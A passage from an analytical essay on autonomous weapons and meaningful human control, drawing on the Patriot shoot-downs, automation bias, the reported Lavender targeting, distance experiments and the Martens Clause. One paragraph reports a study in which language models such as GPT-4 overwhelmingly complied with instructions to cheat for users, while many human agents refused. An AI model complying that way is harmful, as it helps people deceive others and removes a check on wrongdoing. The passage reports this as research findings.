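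An enemy can raise λ on purpose by parking troops among civilian vehicles or making a harmless object look like a target. This is one reason the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. A rate engineers measure on a test range may therefore be far too low for a battlefield.

The deep sea is at the other extreme, and the ICRC gives it as an example of an uncluttered environment. In 1979 the US Navy introduced CAPTOR, a mine it could anchor to the deep ocean floor. The mine's sonar ignored surface ships and listened for submarines. In a war, the mine would have released a torpedo to chase and sink any Soviet submarine it detected. Work thinks the risk of an unintended attack was extremely low, because there were no civilian objects under the sea and the crews of friendly submarines would have known where the minefields were. He exaggerates slightly,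 since civilian submersibles exist, but they are few and do not sound like a Soviet submarine.

If λ is zero, the formula gives zero risk for any area and any length of time. A mine like CAPTOR could then lie on the seabed for a month and be no more likely to sink the wrong vessel on the last day than on the first. By Devitt's measure, too, little can happen during that month to divert the weapon from its users' intent, because they meant to sink enemy submarines and it will sink nothing else.

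But nobody has chosen which submarine it will sink, just as a perfect profile would not have determined which of the four tanks the weapon destroyed. Any of a dozen submarines might pass over a month, and the first crew to come within range will die. The extra time leaves more of the choice undecided without adding any risk of error.

Work would not see this as a defect. He thinks a person exercises appropriate judgement over lethal force when the weapon selects a target as part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. He says people must take responsibility for any significant uncertainty about the outcome, and he treats limits on time and area as ways to keep unintended strikes rare. The ICRC maintains that a weapon could be highly predictable in attacking combatants and still raise ethical concerns about human agency.

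The officers who fired a cruise missile at a bridge had chosen their target but risked killing a busload of passengers. Nobody chose the particular submarine that the mine attacked, but there was little risk of killing anyone by mistake. So if it is wrong to kill the submarine's crew without anyone having chosen them, the reason cannot be the danger of a mistake.

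## Whether a person can still stop the attack

The officers who fired a cruise missile at a bridge could still save the passengers on the bus if they could call the missile off. The ICRC notes that people can deactivate some cruise missiles after launch. Recall, meaning stopping or redirecting a weapon after activation, lets a person act on information she didn't have at launch. It may also shorten the gap between the last human decision and the strike. If an officer watches the missile's camera feed, sees an empty bridge and lets it fly on, she seems to have decided on the attack seconds before impact, even though the launch was two hours earlier.

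With an autonomous weapon, recall might also restore a person's say over the target. Suppose a weapon searching the area with four tanks and sixteen cars finds a vehicle, sends its supervisor a picture and circles for a minute before it dives. If the picture shows a family car, she can stop the attack. If it shows a tank and she lets the weapon continue, she has decided to let it attack that tank, though she did not choose it from the four.

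Letting something happen is not always a decision. Suppose a driving instructor with his own brake pedal sees his pupil pulling out, judges that the gap in the traffic is wide enough and leaves the brake alone. He has decided to let her go, and he would have braked if the gap had been too small. If he had been reading his phone, the car would have pulled out just the same, but he would have decided nothing. Similarly, a supervisor who lets a weapon continue makes a later decision only if she would have stopped it had she seen a good reason to.

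### What it takes to call off an attack

To step in, an operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a communication link or physical controls, according to an ICRC paper for the UN expert group (2019). The ICRC had said in 2018 that a link may have to run both ways, so that the operator can receive information as well as send instructions. The weapon must also carry out the operator's instructions.

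An enemy can cut the radio link between a weapon and its human supervisor by jamming it, which means transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Engineers decide beforehand what the weapon does when this happens. If it attacks only while it is receiving permission, jamming stops the attack. If it attacks unless it receives an order to stop, the attack goes ahead and the supervisor can't stop it. Armed forces have a reason to prefer the second rule, because enemies will jam a weapon if that disarms it. Being able to keep fighting without a link is also one of the main attractions of an autonomous weapon.

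Even without jamming, a weapon under water may have no link to its operator, because seawater absorbs most radio signals within metres. Sound carries much farther, but it travels at only about 1,500 metres per second, so a message from a mine 30 kilometres away takes 20 seconds to arrive and the reply takes another 20. Sound also carries far less data than radio and may reveal where the sender is. Some torpedoes trail a wire back to the submarine that fired them, but the wire can break, and a wire is no use for a mine that waits on the seabed for months after the crew that laid it has left.

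Even with a perfect link, a supervisor may misunderstand what she sees. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Mary Cummings, 2006) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed everyone aboard. The controllers thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. Their display did not show how fast a target's altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings and work it out in their heads or on paper during a battle. Investigators found nothing wrong with the hardware or software.

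Finally, the weapon may fail to respond. A missile in the last second of its dive may be unable to turn away, and a self-destruct mechanism may not work. If 5% of the self-destruct mechanisms on 1,000 mines fail, 50 mines stay live after everyone expects them to be harmless. Some treaties require these mechanisms on certain mines, but even a reliable timer only ends the danger at a time someone set in advance. Nobody can use it to stop the mine from blowing up an ambulance before then.

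Recall works only if the link, the supervisor's awareness, the time available and the weapon's response are all adequate. If each were adequate in 90% of attacks, independently of the others, all four would be adequate in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of attacks. In a real war the failures would probably cluster, since an enemy is likely to jam hardest when supervisors are busiest. Clustering would raise the overall success rate above 66%, but recall would fail most often in heavy fighting, when people might need it most.

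The power to stop an attack is therefore a poor substitute for the duty to approve it. A supervisor who has the communications link, the understanding and the time to veto a strike properly also has what she needs to approve one. The two arrangements differ mainly when one of these is missing, because a weapon that needs approval then does nothing, while one that attacks unless vetoed goes ahead without a further human decision. The best argument for relying on a veto is that some incoming attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to approve each response.

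### When there is no time to judge

A missile that skims the sea may stay below a ship's radar horizon until it is about 25 kilometres away. It then reaches the ship in about 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, or in 28 seconds at 900 metres per second. A close-in gun such as Phalanx can hit it only over roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile covers in five seconds and the faster one in less than two. In that time, an operator would have to notice the object, consider whether it might be a friendly aircraft, and act.

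The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) defends autonomous functions in defensive weapons by arguing that they hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The ICRC largely accepts this. It is not convinced that the need to protect soldiers justifies autonomy in general, since remote control protects them too, but it allows a possible exception where people cannot respond quickly enough, as in missile and close-in air defence.

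An operator beside such a gun may have a switch that stops it, but if the gun fires at a friendly helicopter, the first burst will probably be over before she understands what has happened. She can then turn the gun off, which may prevent it from firing at another helicopter.

The more useful human decision comes earlier, when the captain decides whether to put the gun in automatic mode. If he does so only while he expects missiles and knows his own aircraft are elsewhere, he has made a definite decision about a few minutes and a small area of sky. If he leaves it in that mode all week, he has decided much less, even though the operator sits just as close to the switch.

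### The Patriot accidents

The U.S. Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, can run in a semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, or an automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in air defence, explains how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

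The engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in a more cluttered sky where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When Patriot was first fielded in 1984, the Army's guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army became very confident in it. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned that this confidence was dangerous.

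During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18. According to Cummings, three people died, and operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Hawley counts the two shoot-downs among 11 engagements. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such missiles in self-defence.

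Commanders then tried to give people another chance to check a target before the system fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the units were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on the F-18 instead.

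The launch came very soon after the director's order, but he had not decided to attack anything. The safeguard that commanders had added after the first mistake triggered the second. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment. Hawley also does not believe that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

Patriot crews can also abort an interceptor in flight, so in principle they could still have stopped the attack after launch. An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the director because it thought he had enough evidence after the launch to end the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Major General Michael Vane, a commander at Fort Bliss, described the difficulty of their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by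 one minute of panic". Hawley replies that people cannot stay alert for that long when nothing unusual happens, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. American policy required "positive human control", but in his experience this could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

Hawley had predicted the trouble and clearly feels vindicated, and two accidents are not many to generalise from. But the Army's own inquiry also criticised the training for relying on rote drills, and Hawley reports that similar errors occurred in later tests, particularly when crews met situations they had not trained for. He would keep the automatic mode because, he writes, operators who insisted on judging every target in a large missile attack would be overwhelmed. He therefore argues that crews need longer training and experience of when not to trust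 the system.

After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, took the opposite course and forbade the units to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Because getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

### Trusting the computer

More time would not solve the problem if people used it badly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and ignore, or fail to look for, information that contradicts it. Cummings describes a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect advice from the computer, although they could have checked evidence that contradicted it. This was a simple laboratory task, so we cannot infer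 from it how often trained soldiers would make the same mistake.

A supervisor may make different mistakes depending on whether she must approve an attack or has a limited time to veto it. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* summarises a talk at the UN expert meetings in which the computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued that people who must approve an attack selected by a program do not search for contradictory information, and that people with limited time to veto one risk accepting only the evidence they already have. Requiring approval therefore prevents an attack from going ahead because the supervisor did not respond, but she may still approve it without checking it carefully.

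Cummings worries about people's sense of responsibility as well as their errors. She uses the term "moral buffer" for the distance that a computer lets people put between themselves and their actions. Her clearest example is APACHE, a program that hospitals used to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to inform doctors, but a doctor might come to feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support. The doctor could feel this even at the patient's bedside, so physical closeness does not guarantee that a person will fully make the decision about whether someone dies.

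There is some evidence that people think this way, but it is limited. In one study that Cummings cites, researchers interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that the students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. There is also evidence that institutions can reduce automation bias. Skitka and colleagues found that people who had to justify their strategies and results in a simulated flight made fewer automation bias errors and performed better overall.

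Being able to recall a weapon can even encourage hasty decisions, so a later decision is not necessarily better, even though it uses newer information. Cummings feared that if commanders could redirect a missile within minutes, they would be tempted to skip the careful deliberation that went into attacks with older weapons. Those attacks took months to plan, and nobody could redirect the weapons after launch.

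### Approval in twenty seconds

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that officers in Gaza had been making only very short checks before approving human targets proposed by a computer system called Lavender. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), Lavender rates people by their suspected affiliation with Palestinian armed groups. According to the claims summarised in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), it scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets, and intelligence officers knew it was only 90% accurate.

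One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. +972 adds, in the passage that Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reprints, that the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays interviews from the Guardian in which one source said he had "zero added-value as a human", apart from giving a stamp of approval. Another, who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, said the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier, which is very close to what Cummings means by a moral buffer.

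The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no artificial intelligence system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

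Some of this is compatible with the press reports, since officers might not follow directives. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software identifies militants. The sources are anonymous, and Meyer notes that Fortune could not verify their claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

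If the reported figures are right, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 90% accuracy means that one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. An officer who checked only the target's sex would have caught an error only when the target was a woman, and would have approved a wrongly listed man just as he approved a militant. Like the instructor reading his phone, he could have stopped the attack but was not judging whether he should.

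Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because on either account a person approves the strike on a particular target. But that approval may be worth little, for a reason the United States gave in its 2018 paper. It argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if he were "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommended. The United States was distinguishing human judgement from manual control, but its argument also counts against calling a strike a human decision merely because a person pressed the button.

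American forces later faced similar questions about their own targeting. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the United States and Israel used targeting software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign. That averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to check each target, because many worked at once and some targets had been on lists for years. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that "humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

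An American strike hit a school in Minab and, according to Iranian state media, killed at least 168 children. Critics suspected artificial intelligence, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials and others who blamed human analysts. They said the compound was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers would have had little reason to notice these changes unless they compared the images with older ones. If this account is correct, people had far longer than 20 seconds and still missed the school, while software that compared the images might have found it.

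### How long the gap really is

The time between a human act and a strike is therefore a poor guide to whether a person made the decision. The order that led to the F-18's destruction came just before the launch, but the man who gave it did not mean to fire. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male may do so shortly before the bomb falls and still leave the choice of target to a computer.

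An autonomous weapon can operate for a long time while a person still decides whether it attacks. Suppose a loitering munition has been searching for six hours when it finds a vehicle. It alerts its supervisor, who has a clear picture, a minute to study it and the means to stop the attack. If she recognises an enemy tank and lets the weapon continue, she makes the last human decision within a minute of the strike. If the enemy jams the link just before the alert and the weapon destroys the same tank anyway, the last human decision was to activate the weapon six hours earlier.

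## What remoteness does to the person who decides

When the enemy jams the link to a loitering munition, its supervisor can no longer stop the attack and no longer has to watch it. Many people who object to killing at a distance worry about the second change, because they think it is easier to kill people you can't see.

One claim about distance is that it weakens the restraint of a person who still makes the decision. The ICRC asks instead whether distance can replace a person's decision, so that nobody chooses who dies. Either can be true without the other. The officers who fired a cruise missile at a bridge chose their target, though they may have done so more casually than if they had stood beside the bridge with explosives. An officer who orders crews to mine the deep sea may agonise over the submariners who will drown and still not choose who they are.

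If distance weakens restraint, it does so in people who use artillery and bombers as well as in those who use autonomous weapons. Experiments can test whether it does.

### Grossman and Marshall

In *On Killing* (1995), Dave Grossman, a former U.S. Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, argued that most people strongly resist killing another person and that this resistance falls with distance. He is the best-known military advocate of this view. His scale of distances runs from hand-to-hand fighting to what he called maximum range, where the killer can't make out individual victims without a device such as binoculars or a remote camera. He wrote that he had found no case at that range of anyone refusing to kill or suffering psychiatric trauma from having killed.

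Grossman took much of his evidence for a general resistance to killing from S. L. A. Marshall, a U.S. Army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall claimed that no more than 15 to 25% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle. He said he based this on interviews with whole companies soon after they had fought. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller cast serious doubt on the figure. Marshall's surviving notebooks showed no sign that he had compiled such statistics, and an officer who had attended many of the interviews did not remember him asking who had fired.

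Even if Marshall was right, we can learn little about the effect of distance from his figure, because he gave one rate for riflemen in general rather than separate rates for men 20 metres and 200 metres from the enemy. A rifleman may also hold his fire because he can't see anyone or doesn't want to give away his position. A study would have to vary the distance to find out whether it matters.

### Milgram's experiments

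In 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran experiments in which an experimenter told participants to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every mistake. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram counted how many people went on to the maximum of 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) used his original data sheets to compare the versions of the experiment he had tried. The table shows six of them, each with 40 participants.

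| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Victim in the next room, no cries | 26 |
| Victim in the next room, cries audible | 25 |
| Victim in the same room | 16 |
| Participant holds the victim's hand to the shock plate | 12 |
| Victim in the next room, someone else gives the shocks | 37 |
| Victim in the next room, participant chooses the shock level | 1 |

Obedience fell when the victim was in the same room, but hardly changed when participants could only hear him cry out. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found that obedience fell as the victim came nearer, even after they allowed for 13 other features of the set-up. But only three of those versions differed from the standard one in how near the victim was. Recordings also show that the experimenter often departed from his script, and many participants seem to have doubted that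 the shocks were real.

The last two rows of the table are more relevant to autonomous weapons. When the participant only read out the questions and somebody else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued to the end, compared with 25 when the participant gave the shocks himself. Adding a step between the person and the harm made a larger difference than moving the victim into the next room, though the second person's willingness to give the shocks may also have encouraged the participant. But the user of an autonomous weapon activates it herself, so she is less of a bystander than the man reading out questions.

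Distance made it easier for people to follow an instruction to hurt someone. But when participants chose the shock level themselves, without an instruction, only one in 40 went to the maximum, although the victim was just as far away as in the standard version.

Because Milgram ran the versions of his experiment at different times, something other than distance might explain the results. The psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb therefore randomly assigned 160 people to four arrangements of the rooms, in an experiment described in Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024). For ethical reasons they stopped at the tenth shock, marked 150 volts. When the victim was in the room, 57 of 80 participants obeyed every instruction, compared with 70 of 80 when the victim was elsewhere.

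The location of the person giving the orders mattered nearly as much. In the same experiment, 69 of 80 obeyed fully when the experimenter was in the room and 59 of 80 when he was not. (The totals of the two pairs of figures should match, but they differ by one.) Obedience was highest when the experimenter was close and the victim was out of the room. A drone crew sitting beside its superior officer, thousands of miles from the target, is in much the same position, and so is a soldier who activates an autonomous weapon from a command post.

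These experiments are about people obeying orders to hurt an innocent stranger. We can learn less from them about the commander who gives the orders, or about a soldier who is trained to kill and whose target is trying to kill him.

### Killing from another room

In 2017, Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested people's willingness to kill, using ladybirds because people tend to find them cute or lucky. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how they showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind the insects up. Each student received ten ladybirds in capsules and had to send at least two into the machine. The machine was fake, and no insects died.

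Some students sat two feet from the machine. The rest worked from another room and saw and heard it over a video link. The researchers told half of the remote students that the machine was in the same building and the other half that it was across the country. Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than those who worked remotely. Among the remote students, those who believed the machine was across the country did not kill significantly more than those who believed it was in the building. Rutchick and his colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance.

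If that is right, most of the effect comes from leaving the room, and moving a drone pilot from a base near the front to one in Nevada should add little. The remote students killed more even though they could watch, so a live picture did not fully make up for their absence.

Killing a ladybird is very different from killing a person, and nobody in the experiment had a military reason to do it. According to the British Psychological Society, the psychologists Andy Martens and Spee Kosloff, whose earlier study also had people kill insects, hoped only that such results might "inform the generation of questions" about real killing.

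People's moral judgements fit the same pattern, in that distance alone does little. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, asked people in public places in New York and Boston about a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen unless a man called Joe sends another workman to his death in front of it. In one version Joe drops the man through a trapdoor with a switch beside him, and in another he does it with a remote switch. People rated the two about equally acceptable. They were significantly less willing to accept Joe's pushing the man off the footbridge with a pole. The difference was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is modest. (The paper reports 620 subjects, but its four groups add up to 468.)

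The researchers attribute this difference to "personal force", which a person applies when the force that hits the victim comes from his own muscles. A second experiment, with 366 people, found that personal force mattered only when Joe harmed the man intentionally, not when Joe knocked him off a narrow footbridge as a foreseen side effect of running to a switch. According to FORRT's *Pushing moral buttons*, a record of attempts to replicate the work, another team repeated the earlier tests in 2024 with mixed results. That team again found that people judged an act less acceptable if it involved personal force.

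By this definition, a soldier who shoots a man from across a room uses no personal force, because the explosion in the cartridge drives the bullet. Drones and autonomous weapons don't involve personal force either, though a bayonet does. So if the effect carries over to war, armies lost most of the restraint it provides when they adopted firearms, and autonomous weapons can't weaken it much further. The participants were also judging what Joe did, and their judgments may be a poor guide to what they would do themselves.

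Nagel and Waldmann found something similar about helping. In the five experiments of *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, distance itself did not affect how strongly people felt obliged to help a stranger. Distance had seemed to matter because people usually know more about those nearby, belong to the same group as them and can help them more effectively.

In *On having very long arms*, Nagel and Waldmann found that people judged someone to have a stronger duty to help if her means of helping were near the victim, even if she was far away. A loitering munition puts its user's means of harming, and of holding back, close to the target. If the finding extends to harm, people might expect a distant user to take as much care as a soldier at the scene, though she could do so only if she knew whom the weapon had located.

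### Leaving the details to a machine

None of these experiments let a machine decide anything. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a machine does decide. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, with 597 participants, some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

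About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. That fell to about 75% among people who specified the number the machine should report for each roll, about 50% among those who chose its training examples, and about 15% among those who only set a dial ranging from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar.

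The 15% figure is close to chance. The researchers counted only one of seven settings as honest, so somebody who turned the dial at random would have seemed honest about 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the size of the reported rolls across the groups, and their main findings held. They think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit without having to tell the machine to lie.

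A user who tells a weapon to strike any emitter on a list of hostile radar frequencies has given it something close to an explicit rule. Using a target profile that engineers have trained on examples is closer to the condition in which half the participants cheated, and an order such as "protect this convoy" would be vaguer still. The experiment suggests that people's restraint depends partly on how precisely they have to state what they want. A commander who would refuse to order an attack on a crowded market might give a general instruction that leads to one, without admitting to herself that she had accepted that risk.

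Lying for a few cents is very different from killing. The participants gained by cheating and could see how, whereas a commander normally gains nothing from a civilian's death. The two cases are most alike when the commander wants a target destroyed quickly and would rather not ask what else the weapon may hit.

A further study had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. It found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people. This suggests that vague instructions, rather than machines themselves, cause much of the problem. But when the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though the researchers paid them to comply, while language models such as GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied. Giving a soldier's task to a weapon likewise removes a person who could refuse the order.

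Delegating to a machine does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. It also cites an earlier experiment in which people who had to choose someone else to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give away the least, so delegation can make people less generous even when no machine is involved.

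### Drone crews

Some drone operators report symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), although Grossman's account implies that killing should not traumatize them. They are at his maximum range, because they see their targets only through a camera. But crews often keep the drone over the target after a strike, and *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes them watching as people on the ground carry away bleeding survivors and gather bodies into blankets. In a survey of U.S. Air Force drone operators that the article cites, 4.3% reported moderate to severe PTSD symptoms. This was lower than the 10 to 18% among troops returning from deployment, but higher than the rate of under 1% in drone operators' military records.

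*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) surveyed 715 members of Air Force drone crews, all of whom had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. About 44 of them, or 6.15%, met the criteria for PTSD symptoms, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). The risk was higher among those who had been involved in more events that killed bystanders, those who felt partly responsible for a bystander's death, and those who worked at least 51 hours a week. Long hours were therefore a likely cause, along with watching people die.

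An earlier study found similar rates of stress disorders in drone pilots and pilots who fly in their aircraft. Jean Lin Otto, an epidemiologist who co-wrote it, suggested one reason in Hot Air's *Drone pilots found to develop stress disorders as much as combat pilots* (2013). Drone pilots may stare at the same piece of ground for days and "witness the carnage", whereas pilots in the air leave as soon as they can. So a drone pilot can be physically much farther from the dead than a bomber pilot but psychologically closer to them.

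Crew members' suffering after strikes is good evidence against Grossman's claim that killing at maximum range leaves no trauma. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because those who suffer all took part in the strike, and someone can feel terrible about having killed without having hesitated beforehand.

Some critics think drone crews became less careful. In *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Distance*, Nolan quotes the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who wrote that drone operators relaxed their practices in Pakistan, and that a false belief that drones inevitably minimise suffering hid this "ethical slippage". If he is right, watching their victims closely did not stop operators from relaxing their practices.

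### When the user sees neither target nor result

The person who programs an autonomous weapon may be as far away as a drone pilot, but Leveringhaus writes in the ICRC's blog series that the pilot sees the target and the aftermath, while the programmer does not. The programmer will probably be spared the memories that trouble drone crews. She may also never learn that her weapon killed a family, and so have no reason to choose a smaller area next time.

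She also loses the chance to spare a particular person because of something she sees in him. Leveringhaus recalls the "naked soldiers" in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, men who are defenceless and pose no threat at that moment. Soldiers have sometimes refused to shoot such an enemy even though the law allowed it. The user of an autonomous weapon may be just as merciful, but she can't choose to spare a man bathing in a river if she never sees him. She can show restraint only in what she decides at activation, such as how large an area the weapon searches and for how long.

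The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman described an extreme form of this in a passage on the Holocaust that Nolan also quotes. He argued that many people can take part in genocide without ever consciously facing a moral choice, so they never have to overcome their conscience. People can also fail to face a choice in a lawful attack on enemy armour, though such an attack is nothing like genocide. The claim about restraint then leads to the ICRC's question, because people can show restraint only in decisions they actually make.

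Not seeing the target might also make people behave better. Soldiers who can see the enemy may be frightened or want revenge, while an officer who sets a search's limits hours in advance may be calmer.

The experiments don't settle which effect is stronger. In the ladybird study, every student who worked remotely had a video link, so none was as cut off as the user of a weapon that sends nothing back. In one version of Milgram's experiment, participants could neither see nor hear the victim, but they had met him and had to decide again with every shock whether to continue. A user who activates an autonomous weapon may make one decision about people she has never seen. Köbis and colleagues let a machine fill in the details, but nobody was hurt in their die-roll studies.

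None of these studies tested soldiers using autonomous weapons. A useful experiment would give trained officers the same intelligence about the same village and randomly assign them to one of two tasks. Half would approve or refuse strikes on individual vehicles over live video, and half would decide whether to activate a weapon that searches the village for vehicles by itself. The researchers would keep the expected civilian deaths equal across the two tasks and compare how many deaths each group was prepared to accept. A third group could decide whether to activate the same weapon knowing that they would have to watch the recording afterwards, which would show whether seeing only the result is enough to make people more careful. But the officers would know it was an exercise, and they might choose differently in a war.

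## Why a lawful attack may still be wrong

Suppose an officer lays CAPTOR mines in the deep sea, only where enemy submarines pass, and the mines do not respond to anything else. Three weeks later, one detects and sinks a submarine, and a hundred sailors drown. The submarine was a military objective, no civilians were nearby, and the officer took every feasible precaution, so she complied with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Some critics would still say that she wronged the sailors.

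### Whether the Martens Clause binds

States wrote the Martens Clause into the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and again into the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects combatants as well as civilians under the "principles of humanity" and "public conscience", so it covers the drowned sailors. At the least, it stops a government from arguing that it may use a weapon simply because no treaty forbids it.

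The ICRC notes that lawyers disagree about whether the clause does more than that. Some regard it as a binding test that every weapon must pass, others as an ethical guide. If it is a binding test, the officer's attack may have been unlawful because it offended against humanity, even though it broke no specific rule. If it is only a guide, the attack was lawful, and similar attacks will be too until states agree on a rule against such weapons.

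On either view, someone has to work out what humanity requires. The ICRC points to earlier cases in which moral revulsion preceded the law. In 1918 it appealed to states' "feeling of humanity" against chemical weapons, and similar appeals preceded the bans on blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel mines in 1997. But these bans are fairly weak precedents for autonomous weapons, because the people who campaigned for them objected to what the weapons did to their victims. A sailor killed by an autonomous mine that fires a torpedo drowns just as he would if a submarine crew had aimed it. The ICRC accepts that the earlier debates were about effects, whereas the objection to autonomous weapons is also about process.

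### The chance to think again

Leveringhaus, writing in the ICRC's blog series, argues that the decision to kill is so grave that there should be an opportunity to reconsider it, even when the target is lawful. Causal and temporal distance make it harder to change one's mind, which he considers a strong argument against weapons that automate the whole kill chain. He wants to preserve the opportunity to reconsider, but does not think people should always choose mercy. He writes that it would be wrong not to shoot a hostage taker who is threatening a small child.

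One of Walzer's "naked soldier" cases, retold in Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, shows what someone might do with that opportunity. At Anzio, in Italy, during the Second World War, some British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring day, unaware that they could shoot him. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant thought they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

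Heller, an international lawyer, has some sympathy with the sergeant. The German was a trained soldier who would go back to fighting, and for all his enemies knew, he might later execute prisoners. Heller adds that mercy towards lawful targets does an army no harm only while it is rare. These are good reasons for shooting the German, but they do not show that nobody needed to decide. The sergeant was complaining that his men had decided badly. An autonomous weapon targeting soldiers at Anzio would have fired as soon as the German matched its target profile, without anyone weighing the secrecy of the trenches against his life.

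Heller treats sparing such a man as a purely ethical choice, because in his view the law lets soldiers kill an enemy combatant anywhere and at any time unless he has surrendered, been captured or been too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC maintains that the law is narrower, because the principles of military necessity and humanity limit the force used against a lawful target to what a legitimate military purpose requires. If the ICRC is right, soldiers who could easily have captured the German may have had a legal reason not to shoot him.

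Heller also doubts that mercy is common enough to matter. He cites figures indicating that about 90% of soldiers in the Vietnam War fired at the enemy in combat. But a soldier who holds his fire may be frightened rather than merciful, and many who fire are themselves being shot at, so the figures are weak evidence of how often soldiers spare a man who is sunbathing.

A long delay can leave time to reconsider. Officers who can recall a cruise missile have two hours to change their minds, while a rifleman has none after he fires. But the rifleman was watching his target until then, and could have decided not to shoot because of what he saw. The officer who laid the mines cannot stop them or learn that a submarine is approaching.

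Artillery and bombing also often kill people without giving the attacker a chance to reconsider. Heller writes that mercy plays no part when a bombardier drops bombs from 25,000 feet or a soldier fires a rocket at a target 50 miles away. Armies also use "barrage fire" to fill an area with shells instead of aiming at a particular target, and "distributed fire" when they don't know exactly where in an area the enemy is. If it is wrong to kill anyone whom the killer had no chance to look at and spare, armies have been doing wrong on an enormous scale for more than a century.

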